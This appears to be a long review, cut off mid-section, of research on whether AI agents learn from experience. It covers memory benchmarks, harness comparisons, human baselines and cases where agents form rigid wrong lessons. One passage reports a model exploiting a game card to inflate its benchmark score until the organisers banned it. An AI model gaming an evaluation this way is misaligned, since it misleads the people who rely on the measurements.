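A test can also include a long history without measuring whether the system learns from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that many memory tests give the system a finished set of conversations and then ask questions about them. These tests measure recall rather than improvement. The survey also argues that outcomes in the world and corrections from users are better evidence of learning than lessons an agent writes for itself, because an agent can store a wrong lesson and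 later retrieve it as fact.

Researchers can keep the final test the same and change what comes before it, as *AhaBench* (2026) does. In one part of the benchmark, a person teaches the agent a computation, and the agent then applies it to new inputs. A difference in scores then can't come from easier questions.

Selecting tasks with room to improve can bias the results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) runs coding agents with and without memory, and keeps a task only if the agent without memory fails at least one of four attempts and some candidate memory is known to help a reference model. This selection is useful for comparing memory systems. But it excludes tasks on which no available memory helped, so the average benefit on the remaining tasks probably overstates how much memory helps with ordinary coding work.

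### From streams of tasks to controlled sequences

Benchmark designers adopted these conditions gradually. According to Li and colleagues, StreamBench in 2024 gave systems a stream of inputs with feedback. LifelongAgentBench followed in 2025 with interdependent tasks in interactive environments, organised around predefined skills such as particular database commands. SWE-Bench-CL, the chronological coding benchmark from Joshi and colleagues, dates from the same year. Later designs add more control over what there is to learn, or make each task much larger. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), every task is a whole machine-learning project in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs code and picks a final solution.

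Doing one task in a sequence doesn't guarantee that it helps with the next. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters using two kinds of task sequence. In a naive stream, nothing ensures that earlier work is useful later, while a compositional stream is arranged so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. They ran several memory designs on both, including their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out experiences that seem unreliable.

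The coding scores, which Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists, differ sharply between the two:

| Memory design | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| AWM | 44.5% | 39.6% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| MemProbe | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| ReMem | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| LangMem | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| ExpRAG | 39.6% | 62.5% |
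| DC-RS | 35.4% | 48.6% |

On the naive stream, every memory design did worse than no memory, some only slightly, and nine points separated the best from the worst. On the compositional stream, the same designs were spread over 27 points and ranked differently. AWM, which stores procedures from successful attempts, fell from first among them to last. ExpRAG beats the no-memory agent by almost 18 points when there is something to reuse, but a developer who had only the naive results would reasonably conclude that memory is useless for coding and reject ExpRAG.

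The contrast was similar for research questions that need many searches. The best design answered 55% of them correctly in the naive stream and 90% in the compositional one, according to Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code*. Some of that difference may come from the questions themselves.

The result didn't hold in every test Shu and colleagues ran. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, the agent without memory succeeded 64.4% of the time, while three memory designs ranged from 58.9% to 66.7% on the naive stream, according to Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*. On the block stream, a second arrangement of the tasks, two of the three designs matched the no-memory agent exactly and MemProbe fell to 60%, according to Wizwand's *Agent task performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Block Stream*. So changing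 the order of the tasks isn't always enough to reveal a benefit from memory.

A compositional stream is also a favourable setting, because the researchers know it contains useful material. It can show that a memory design can reuse earlier work, but not how often an ordinary job offers the chance. The coding gains may be narrow. On new coding tasks outside the streams, the best score was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one, which suggests that the agents had mostly saved reusable solutions and hadn't become much better programmers.

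### Months of work and human beginners

All of these tests are much shorter than the six months employers allow a new employee. Asawa's longest sequence has 120 poker hands, and Chen's has 200 tasks. *SCLATE* (2026) provides software for running agents through simulated days or weeks, and part of *AhaBench* has an agent run a business for a simulated year. But a simulated year contains only the events its designers wrote or generated. It probably leaves out most of what Patel's editors picked up, such as a client's reaction to a clip or a colleague's remark about why the last one did badly.

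Human comparisons are rare and hard to do well. Li and colleagues had people play their games, but they report results only for the top one, three and five players, ranked by each player's best score, so the results don't show how well a typical person would do.

Gain is even harder to measure in people, because nobody can make an employee forget the first nineteen reports before writing the twentieth. An employer could approximate this by giving the twentieth report to a newcomer with similar qualifications and access to the same documents, and repeating the test with enough people to average out differences in talent. Testing an agent against a fresh copy of itself would be far cheaper. Comparing the gains of people and agents would test Patel's claim directly, but normalising them would be difficult because nobody knows the highest possible score for most real jobs.

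## How much do current agents improve with experience?

Current agents do improve with experience, but the best system in the broadest test made only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents gain most when they can reuse facts or data they have already collected, and little when they have to work out an opponent's habits from a series of poker hands or the pattern behind a disease from several incomplete studies.

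### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

The broadest test is Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026 and which covers six kinds of work. Its database task shows most clearly what an agent is supposed to learn. The task has 40 questions, and the agent earns more points for using fewer queries. The database holds Amazon product reviews and covers 150,000 office products, electronics and musical instruments.

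The database is deliberately awkward in ways that real ones often are. Tables and columns have unhelpful names, so the agent has to discover that "g2_reviews" holds the electronics reviews and that "prc" means price. Electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. One column looks like a product's average rating, but it holds an old 30-day average and is mostly empty. A wrong answer scores zero. An agent that has already run into these problems should need fewer queries for the next question.

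After question 20, the researchers change the database to imitate a half-finished migration to a new design. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old price column is still there, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier can get a plausible answer from the old prices without seeing an error message. Another new column shows which reviews of office products came from verified purchases, but it covers only 70% of those reviews.

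Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did best on this task, scoring 22.1 points out of 40, compared with 8.2 when it started each question afresh. Experience seems to have prevented failures more than it made the agent faster. When the same model ran with its full history in context, its advantage over the agent without experience came mainly from questions on which that agent scored zero, because it had given a wrong answer or used up its queries. The published totals combine the questions from before and after the migration, so they don't show how well each system adapted to it.

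### Where the best system gained

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest average normalised gain across the six tasks, 25.4%. The table shows its result on each task, calculated from the published totals, and how many systems did better with experience than without.

| Task | Share of possible improvement made | Systems that gained, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 71% | 12 |
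| Questions about a database | 25% | 12 |
| Finding radio transmitters | 24% | 12 |
| Fixing bugs in two libraries | 23% | 8 |
| Estimating survival from disease studies | 7% | 5 |
| Poker | 3% | 7 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the average. Without it, the average would be about 16%.

In that task, the agent works for a fictional furniture shop with branches in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each round it receives one branch's sales for the past year and has to predict demand over the next five years, including at branches whose figures it can't currently see. With experience, Sonnet's forecasts were off by about 17% of actual sales on average, compared with 57% without it. Most of the improvement came within the first three rounds.

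Some of this gain comes from having more data. The shop deletes its old sales files each year, but an agent with experience can keep copies. By the fourth round it has figures from several years and more than one branch, while the agent without experience has one year from one branch. The radio task is similar, since the agent mainly has to remember which transmitters it has already seen. Keeping such records is useful, as it would be for a human employee, but it is a fairly simple kind of learning, and a good filing system could provide much of it.

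Poker requires the agent to draw conclusions from what it remembers. The agent plays 120 hands against opponents that follow fixed rules. One of them calls every bet, so a player who noticed this would stop bluffing and bet heavily on good cards. Sonnet won 340 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets in each hand) with experience and 317 without, a difference that could be chance. A simulated expert that knew the opponents' rules would have won about 1,139. With notes instead of its full history, Sonnet won only 115, so experience apparently made it much worse.

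Results were similarly weak on the disease task, in which agents combine five sets of biased studies. Sonnet's gain was smaller than its margin of error, and seven of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it.

### Newer models

All 12 systems run on models that are now several releases old. In late November, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard still listed only those 12, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 as the newest models. Sonnet with its full history and Sonnet in Claude Code are tied on the leaderboard at 24.1%, so the order at the top is uncertain.

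When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported testing the model on Slay the Spire, a deck-building card game, with and without files for keeping notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. The announcement doesn't give the scores, so the improvement could have tripled from a very small amount.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives more information about newer models. Earthborne Rangers is a board game about exploring a wilderness, and it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. The agent plays the opening part of the game ten times. Each playthrough offers up to 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent's score is the better of its last two playthroughs, so it can use the first eight to experiment. To measure how much the extra practice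 helped, Epoch AI also runs the same model with only two playthroughs, both of which count, and subtracts that score from the ten-playthrough score.

In July 2026, practice either made no clear difference to each model's score or lowered it. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives (almost a quarter of the total) after extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. Agents can carry specific information forward only in their notes and in the summaries that replace old text, so these models have probably become better at writing and using notes.

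In an outside audit, Generality Labs argued that the setup holds agents back, one reason being that nothing makes them clean up contradictory notes. Epoch AI accepts that different software might bring out more learning, but wants to measure how well models manage their notes unaided. In September, Epoch AI banned one card after GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when the model used it to avoid much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had used the same trick. Epoch AI found that the ban barely affected several other models, so their older scores are probably still comparable.

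### Do people learn faster?

Learn2Play Bench, the set of 20 text games with hidden rules, was published in October 2026, and its results cover both recent models and people. Li and colleagues had each agent play most games five times and the five hardest ten times. They repeated each series three times, wiping the agent's memory in between. Each score is a percentage of the best score known or estimated to be possible, and the hardest games count three times as much as the others.

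The researchers also recruited college students, and 21 to 30 of them played each game. The table below shows the students' results and those of some of the agents. The models ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, unless the table lists another harness.

| Player | Best game | Average game | Points added per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
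| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

The top row supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the best people reach higher scores than the best agents, but the comparison favours people. The researchers chose the best student separately for each game, using the same best scores that they then compared with the agents' results, so the 84.3 may combine the results of up to 20 students. An agent's figure is the average of its best score from each of three runs. If those scores were 40, 60 and 80, the agent would get 60, while three students with the same scores would put 80 in the top row. Even with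 this advantage, the best three students averaged slightly less than Claude Opus 5.5.

The average for all students, which appears only in an appendix, better reflects how a typical person did. It was 43.6, well below the leading agents' scores and also below the 53.4 that Claude Opus 5 reached with no memory of its earlier games. The students' scores rose by an average of 2.7 points per game, about half as fast as Claude Opus 5.5's.

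These figures don't establish that agents learn faster than people. The students couldn't write programs or use AI tools, while agents could write code to work out a hidden rule. Some students may also have stopped trying. When the task was to predict a machine's outputs, one of the two highest-scoring students tested the machine 40 times in the second game and never in later games. The students were paid to take part, but only the highest scorers got a reward for doing well. An employee with a career at stake might try harder.

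People and agents also played differently. After a worse game, the top three students set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for several versions of Claude Opus 5. The students also repeated fewer of their moves. Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more, while agents stay with a strategy that partly works. That may be right, but the 33% figure is based on only 39 setbacks, and choosing students for their high best scores makes new personal bests more likely among them.

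Epoch AI's human comparison was smaller but more demanding for each participant. Thirteen people finished, each with up to 60 paid hours to learn the board game. Bonuses for reaching set scores gave weaker players an incentive too. The best of the thirteen completed all 21 objectives. Until recently, models were far behind expert players, but since GPT-6 Astra some leading models have scored higher on average than the median person. Asawa and colleagues are still working on a human comparison for some of their tasks.

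### When the details change

Half of the Learn2Play games change their visible details each time but keep the same rule. In *Poisoner*, the player chooses dishes for a king from a menu that is different each time, and has to work out his tastes from what he accepts. In one series, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its first five games, even though the king had rejected some dishes in that position. Claude Opus 5 worked out what the accepted dishes had in common and repeatedly got full marks with new menus.

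To measure the effect of these changes, Li and colleagues also ran the same games without them. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per game when nothing changed and by 3.5 when the details changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement fell much more, from 4.9 to 2.2. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly more when the details changed, by 3.6 compared with 3.2, but a difference that small may be chance.

The harness matters here too. In OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol improved about half as fast when details changed as when they stayed the same, but it showed no slowdown in Codex, its developer's own harness.

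So the fifth earlier claim, that lessons do not carry over to changed situations, is too strong for the best current agents, which can apply a learned rule to a new scene. But these games change only appearances, so the rules agents learn always stay true. The migration in the database task better tests whether agents drop lessons that have stopped being true.

### Linked jobs for a simulated employee

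Games and puzzles leave out most of what an office worker does. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is closer to office work. It has 120 series of five linked assignments, written by more than 50 professionals. The paper calls each series a ladder because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next.

One ladder is about maintaining a computer chip. The agent has to list which recent design fixes affect the company's chips, then use that list to find out why a counter gives wrong readings. It then has to adapt the fixes to the older design the company uses, satisfy a security reviewer, and write a notice for customers who have already bought chips. Later assignments use findings from earlier ones, as they would in a real job.

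Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 systems, passing 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a separate run, agents that failed a level were told which general area was wrong and could revise their work once. With this feedback and one revision allowed, Opus 5 passed 47.7% of levels and finished 28 of the 120 ladders (23.3%). The median system passed 62.5% of first levels but only 8.3% of fifth levels.

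These scores may understate the quality of the agents' work. A submission fails if it misses any item on its checklist, which averages 27 items, and every level the agent doesn't reach also counts as failed. The automated grader agrees with human graders on 96.9% of items. If its errors were random and independent, a perfect submission would pass all 27 items only about 42% of the time. The real effect must be smaller, because Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels on a single submission, but grading errors may still have ended some ladders early.

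The median system's score rose by 5.3 percentage points when it could revise its work. The rise includes points from later levels that the agent reached only because a revision succeeded. This is evidence about how agents respond to feedback on the same assignment, but it doesn't measure whether an agent does better on its fortieth ladder because of the previous 39.

Agents kept their notes and other saved state from one ladder to the next. The paper describes a comparison that would test whether this helped, by resetting the harness before each ladder, but doesn't report one. Pass rates within ladders can't show whether it helped either. With one submission per level, Opus 5 reached the fifth level of 30 ladders and passed that level on 24 of them (80%), about the same as its pass rate on first levels, although later levels have longer checklists. Experience may have helped, but the agent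 reached the fifth level only on ladders that suited it, which could also explain the pass rate.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) tested more directly whether an agent does better on its second day than on its first. In its benchmark, Trainee-Bench, the agent works as an intern who has to audit transactions, attend meetings on time, monitor a website or plan an advertising campaign. It has to find some of the information it needs in files or by asking simulated colleagues. In each of the 50 two-day scenarios, the second day had the same types of task in the same order as the first, but with different names, files and numbers. Between the two days, the agent found out which steps it had missed and wrote lessons for itself.

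Performance fell overall. The scores below are the average share of required steps that the agent completed.

| Model and tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o, easy tasks | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all tasks | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy tasks | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard tasks | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Fu and colleagues think the lessons were too narrow. An agent that missed one step on Monday might miss a different one on Tuesday, when Monday's lesson would be irrelevant or misleading. The problem would be worst on easy tasks, where the agent made fewer mistakes to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't run the second day without the lessons, so they can't rule out that the second day was harder.

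Both models are also old. GPT-4o completed 13% of tasks in the one-day version of the test, while GLM-5, a 2026 model, completed 45%. Nobody has published two-day results for newer models, so the fall from one day to the next is weak evidence about current agents.

In a separate experiment, people gave GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks, and its score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. So the model could do much of the work once someone told it how to approach the task. Its own lessons had raised its score on hard tasks by only 0.04.

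### Where the tests agree and conflict

Continual Learning Bench and Learn2Play Bench both compare agents with and without their earlier experience, and the size of the effect is similar. In the games, Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 without memory and 48.0 with a full record of its earlier games. That is 24% of the possible improvement:

(48.0 − 31.9) ÷ (100 − 31.9) ≈ 0.24

The same calculation gives 18% for Claude Opus 5. In Continual Learning Bench, systems that kept their full history achieved between 6% and 25% of the possible improvement. The tasks and scoring are too different for an exact comparison, but these results suggest that this simple method achieves at most about a quarter of the possible improvement. Some harnesses may do better. Claude Code raised Opus 5's average in the games to 62.3, but Li and colleagues didn't run it there without memory.

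The tests also show that the highest-scoring agent isn't always the one that improves most. Among the models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved faster. In Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, though their margins of error overlap. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback and a second attempt raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 13.2 points and Claude Opus 5's by 5.5.

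Trainee-Bench is the only one of the four in which performance fell over time. The old models it tested probably explain only part of the decline, because GPT-5 Mini also scored poorly in the Learn2Play games but still improved. The amount of practice may also matter, since agents in Trainee-Bench had only one day's experience of each type of task, while agents in the Learn2Play games could test an idea, see it fail and try another.

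The results from the board game conflict more sharply with those from the text games. In July, Epoch AI found no clear learning in any model it had tested on the board game, yet all 11 models that Li and colleagues ran on the text games in OpenCode improved, including some much weaker ones. The most likely reason is the difference in the games' length. The text games are short enough for an agent to keep a fairly complete record of its earlier attempts. A single playthrough of the board game, Earthborne Rangers, fills the context several times over, so the agent has to decide what to write down long before it knows what will matter. An agent working in an office for six months would have the same problem over a much longer period, so the results from short games probably overestimate how much it would learn.

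## Why does stored experience often fail to improve later work?

Stored experience often fails to improve an agent's later work because the agent draws the wrong lesson from it, or keeps the right lesson but doesn't use it. The storage method also matters. Keeping a complete record usually works about as well as more elaborate methods, possibly because a summary leaves out evidence the agent would later need to correct itself.

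### The same model with different memories

Asawa and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with four kinds of memory on the six tasks in Continual Learning Bench. Full history keeps everything the agent has seen and done in its context unless the context overflows. With a notepad, the model updates its notes at every turn and gets them back at the start of the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts short memories and loads the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and updates it after each task.

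The table shows each method's normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement it achieved. The figures for single tasks are calculated from the published totals.

| Task | Full history | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting sales | 57% | 42% | 53% | 13% |
| Finding radio transmitters | 38% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Questions about a database | 24% | 36% | 19% | 7% |
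| Fixing bugs in two libraries | 7% | 27% | 6% | 18% |
| Estimating survival from disease studies | −2% | −3% | −48% | 13% |
| Poker | −4% | −2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 20.1% | 20.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| Cost of a full run | $18.40 | $18.30 | $14.30 | $62.80 |

The paper's main finding is that full history beats systems built to manage memory. ACE fits this finding, since it cost more than three times as much as full history and improved less than half as much. Mem0 is an exception, because with GPT-5.4 it improved as much as full history for the same price, although its average score was lower because it started lower. Mem0 did better when the agent needed particular facts about a database or a codebase, and worse on the radio task, where the agent has to report up to 13 channels every time and a search that returns ten memories may miss some.

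The notepad's low average comes mostly from the disease task, and that result may be largely luck because it depends on a single run without experience. Without experience, GPT-5.4 scored 1.38 on this task in the notepad harness and 0.38 in the ACE harness. If the disease task were excluded, the notepad's average would be 19%, compared with 24% for full history and 25% for Mem0. The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain gave somewhat different figures in late November, with Mem0 at 22.4%, full history at 18.9%, the notepad at 15.6% and ACE at 7.7%.

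The best method also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more with full history than with a notepad (25.4% against 18.2%). Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with the notepad (9.4% against 6.2%), but that difference is within the margins of error.

### The ranking changes between models

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on the text games in Learn2Play Bench. Their simplest method puts the complete record of earlier games into the context. Reflexion has the model write lessons after each game, such as which actions failed and what to try next. ReasoningBank turns each game into a few reusable pieces of reasoning. AWM (Agent Workflow Memory) extracts multi-step procedures from successful games only. EvoTest rewrites both the agent's instructions and a small program that picks out important facts about the game state between games.

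These are the average scores, out of 100:

| Method | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| AWM | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |
| No memory of earlier games | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |

With Kimi K3, the complete record tied with EvoTest and beat Reflexion by almost eight points. With Claude Opus 5, the complete record only matched Reflexion, perhaps because Opus 5 writes better lessons. EvoTest came first by three points, but that lead could be chance because each method had only three runs per game. The complete record also lost its advantage in rate of improvement. Kimi K3 improved fastest with the complete record, at 4.7 points per game, whereas Opus 5 improved by about 2.9 with the complete record, Reflexion or ReasoningBank.

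The coding harness OpenCode lets the model decide when to review earlier feedback or check a plan. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 both did better with OpenCode than with any method in the table. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 with OpenCode, worse than with no memory, so a weaker model may need a fixed procedure.

### From one failure to a ban

Li and colleagues also read the logs, because averages don't show why experience failed to help. The examples they found show how a failure can happen, but not how often.

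In the game GemForge, the player combines ingredients into gems and fuses gems into more valuable ones. An Opus 5 agent using EvoTest had tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. Its instructions at first included an accurate record of this result, but by the fifth game they included a ban on all fusion of second- and third-tier gems, even a combination that would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791 points. Its score had levelled off before the fifth game, so the ban may not have caused the plateau, but it ruled out the most promising way to score higher.

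An agent can make this mistake without a separate summarising step. Another Opus 5 agent played GemForge in OpenCode, where earlier games remain available during the session. After a failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" and treated its list of recipes as complete. From then on it repeated a plan worth 426 points, just over half the maximum. The plan worked well enough that the agent had no new failure to investigate. If the agent had noted only that one particular pair of gems had failed, the other pairs would have remained open to testing.

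### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

The GPT-5 Mini agent that, despite a king's rejections, kept serving him the first dish on the menu had saved a policy of always choosing the same position. Kimi K3 made better use of the same kind of feedback. It compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness made no difference, then ruled out temperature and began testing saltiness.

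Agents can also abandon a good belief too quickly. In one run of the sales-forecasting task, an agent scored 0.945, which meant its total error was 5.5% of actual sales. It decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, and changed its forecast to about 228 a year with no growth. The next score was 0.936, so it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. Its forecast for 2039 more than doubled, from 228 to 499, because of a 0.009 drop in a score that covered 75 separate predictions.

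The database migration makes outdated beliefs harmful, because queries of the old price column still run but now give wrong answers. It also moves the dates of musical instrument reviews into new columns and blanks 30% of the old date entries, so an old query that counts reviews by date will miss some without producing an error.

In an August 2026 talk on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, Parth Asawa explained that the agents are told about the migration and find out when an answer is wrong. Yet the paper reports that leading systems are often "rigid in early, incorrect beliefs". Asawa tentatively suggested that a model may be confident in notes it has already written and find them hard to revise. Consistent with this, the notepad gained less than full history on the database task with all three models that the researchers tested with both. But Mem0, which also relies on written memories,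 gained more than either with GPT-5.4.

### Recalling a lesson and using it

An agent can have the right lesson in its context and still fail. In the game Haunted Inn, the player must assign guests to rooms without breaking hidden taboos. An Opus 5 agent had worked out that actors and scholars can't have neighbouring rooms and that guests carrying lanterns can't have rooms with mirrors. It then put each guest in any room that was safe at the time, which left no safe room for the last actor. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already identified the taboos but hadn't planned ahead. In the next game, it kept rooms free for guests with few options. Its score rose from 100 to 115, though the guests were different and may have been easier to place.

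*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests the difference between recalling new information and being able to use it. It generates questions from news events, changes to open-source software interfaces, and users' changing personal histories. The questions cover six abilities, illustrated here with the company whose financial year starts in April:

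| Ability | What the assistant would have to do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Recall that the financial year starts in April |
| Temporal update | Stop using April after the company switches to a calendar year |
| Referential resolution | Work out which subsidiary "the business we bought in May" means |
| Composition | Combine the April start with a rule that bonuses are due in the third quarter, and answer "October to December" |
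| Implicit relevance | Use the April start when planning a budget, though nobody has mentioned the financial year |
| Boundary awareness | Recognise that it doesn't know when a new subsidiary's year starts |

A simple memory test covers only the first row. The researchers found common, systematic failures both in systems that look up new information and in those that train it into the weights. Training a fact into the weights therefore doesn't guarantee a model will apply it. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), which describes another test of updated knowledge, gives the example of a model that has memorised that H&M left Russia but still recommends shopping at H&M in Moscow.

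In the disease task, one agent failed to recognize for itself that earlier data was relevant. In the fifteenth of its 20 studies, it had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which depended on information missing from the new study, such as family history. The agent had seen relevant data in earlier studies and had referred to its notes before, but this time it decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and didn't apply. It submitted the new study's overall survival rates for all 28 groups and scored 0.005, when the best possible average was about 0.162.

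### Do summaries destroy the evidence?

Li and colleagues think the complete record can work well because the original evidence remains available when the agent needs to revise a conclusion. They acknowledge that the GemForge case doesn't prove this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the idea more directly with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. GPT-5.4 went through the same stream of puzzles in the same order under each condition, updating its memory as it went. The researchers varied what it could do in each update:

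| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting lessons did the most damage. Hiding the old lessons helped a lot, which suggests that a poor early lesson can distort later ones. Deleting lessons also helped, so the damage didn't come only from discarding information. Even the best way of writing lessons was 6.6 points worse than keeping the raw records, which the researchers attribute to information lost when the model first summarised a puzzle.

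In one test, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without any memory. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons in one update covering the whole set, but only about half by the tenth round when it updated them after every puzzle. In ten runs of the experiment on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds. Because the solutions were correct, errors in the source material can't explain the decline.

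Newer models had the same trouble when they had full control over their memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. Some fall from a peak is likely by chance, since the peak is the highest of several measurements. But GPT-5.5 finished ten points below its score without memory, while Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its own.

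In the logs that Zhang and colleagues examined, lessons appear to go wrong in several ways. The model may combine experiences that don't belong together, or leave out the conditions under which a lesson applies. Lessons drawn from a run of similar puzzles can also fail on slight variations. On a simulated shopping site, one saved procedure made an agent keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Deleting that procedure improved the agent's success rate.

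Summaries sometimes help more than raw records, however. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini on jobs in simulated phone apps, such as finding information or sending messages. The model succeeded 48.3% of the time without memory, 46.4% with raw records of earlier jobs as examples, and 56.1% with lessons selected for the new job. A typical lesson is to look up people's addresses in the contacts app before emailing them.

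The test design probably explains much of the difference. Allard and colleagues kept the same apps but changed all the contacts, files and appointments, so most details in the old records were useless and only the procedures carried over. In the database task, however, the agent needs the details. How often lessons are rewritten also matters. Allard's agent wrote a lesson after each job and stored it in a pool, whereas the worst results in the puzzle experiment came from repeatedly rewriting old lessons.

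Allard and colleagues also found that lessons from failures led to a higher success rate than lessons from successes (58.9% versus 49.9%). The advantage came entirely from jobs that involved searching for information. This finding may help explain why AWM, which ignores failed games, did so poorly in Learn2Play Bench, since a failed attempt is often the best clue to a hidden rule.

Lost evidence therefore explains the damage from repeated rewriting better than it explains the failure of stored experience in general. The OpenCode agent that stopped fusing gems still had access to its earlier games, and the Haunted Inn agent had learned the taboos correctly. Even Zhang and colleagues' experiments include exceptions. On one set of app-based tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE and at most 70% with any selection of raw records. In Zhu and colleagues' coding experiment, a short summary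 of the right earlier task also helped more than the full record.

### Why agents can't keep everything

If raw records often work best, an agent could simply keep them all. The trouble is that a model has to process its context again every time it produces an output. Suppose each game adds h tokens to the record and requires m calls to the model. In game n, the agent sends the records of n − 1 earlier games m times. Over N games, the old records therefore add up to:

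mh × N(N − 1) ÷ 2 tokens

Playing ten times as many games would mean processing roughly a hundred times as much old text. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't change how quickly the total grows.

Keeping the complete record is noticeably more expensive even in short games. Opus 5 used 3.52 million tokens and cost $3.09 per game with the complete record, compared with 0.52 million tokens and $0.79 with Reflexion, for practically the same average score. A long enough record also overflows the context. Li and colleagues' method then drops the oldest games, so it also loses evidence, whether or not that evidence is still useful.

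Context length may do less harm to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues padded the context to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. But unlike padding, months of real work would include outdated facts and failed attempts that resemble the current task.

Some compression of stored experience can help. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) grouped similar memories and kept a smaller set. A moderate reduction worked better than keeping everything because it removed repetition and left a wider variety of strategies. Heavy compression removed essential information and made the agent worse.

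A compromise is to put short lessons in the context and keep the full records in storage, with a link from each lesson to the attempts behind it. Li and colleagues suggest this, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends it. In GemForge, an agent that followed the link from its ban on fusion would have found a single failed attempt with jade and opal. But it would first need a reason to question the ban, and an agent whose plan partly works may never follow the link.

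## Why are deployed models not retrained continuously on their use?

Developers rarely retrain deployed models continuously, because each round of training can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change, and any damage reaches every user. Users' feedback is also hard to interpret, and safety test results become less reliable once the model changes. Such training is still possible. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has updated models several times a day based on users' reactions, though these updates don't teach the models about any one user's workplace.

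### What new training does to old abilities

In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights like this:

θ′ = θ − ηg

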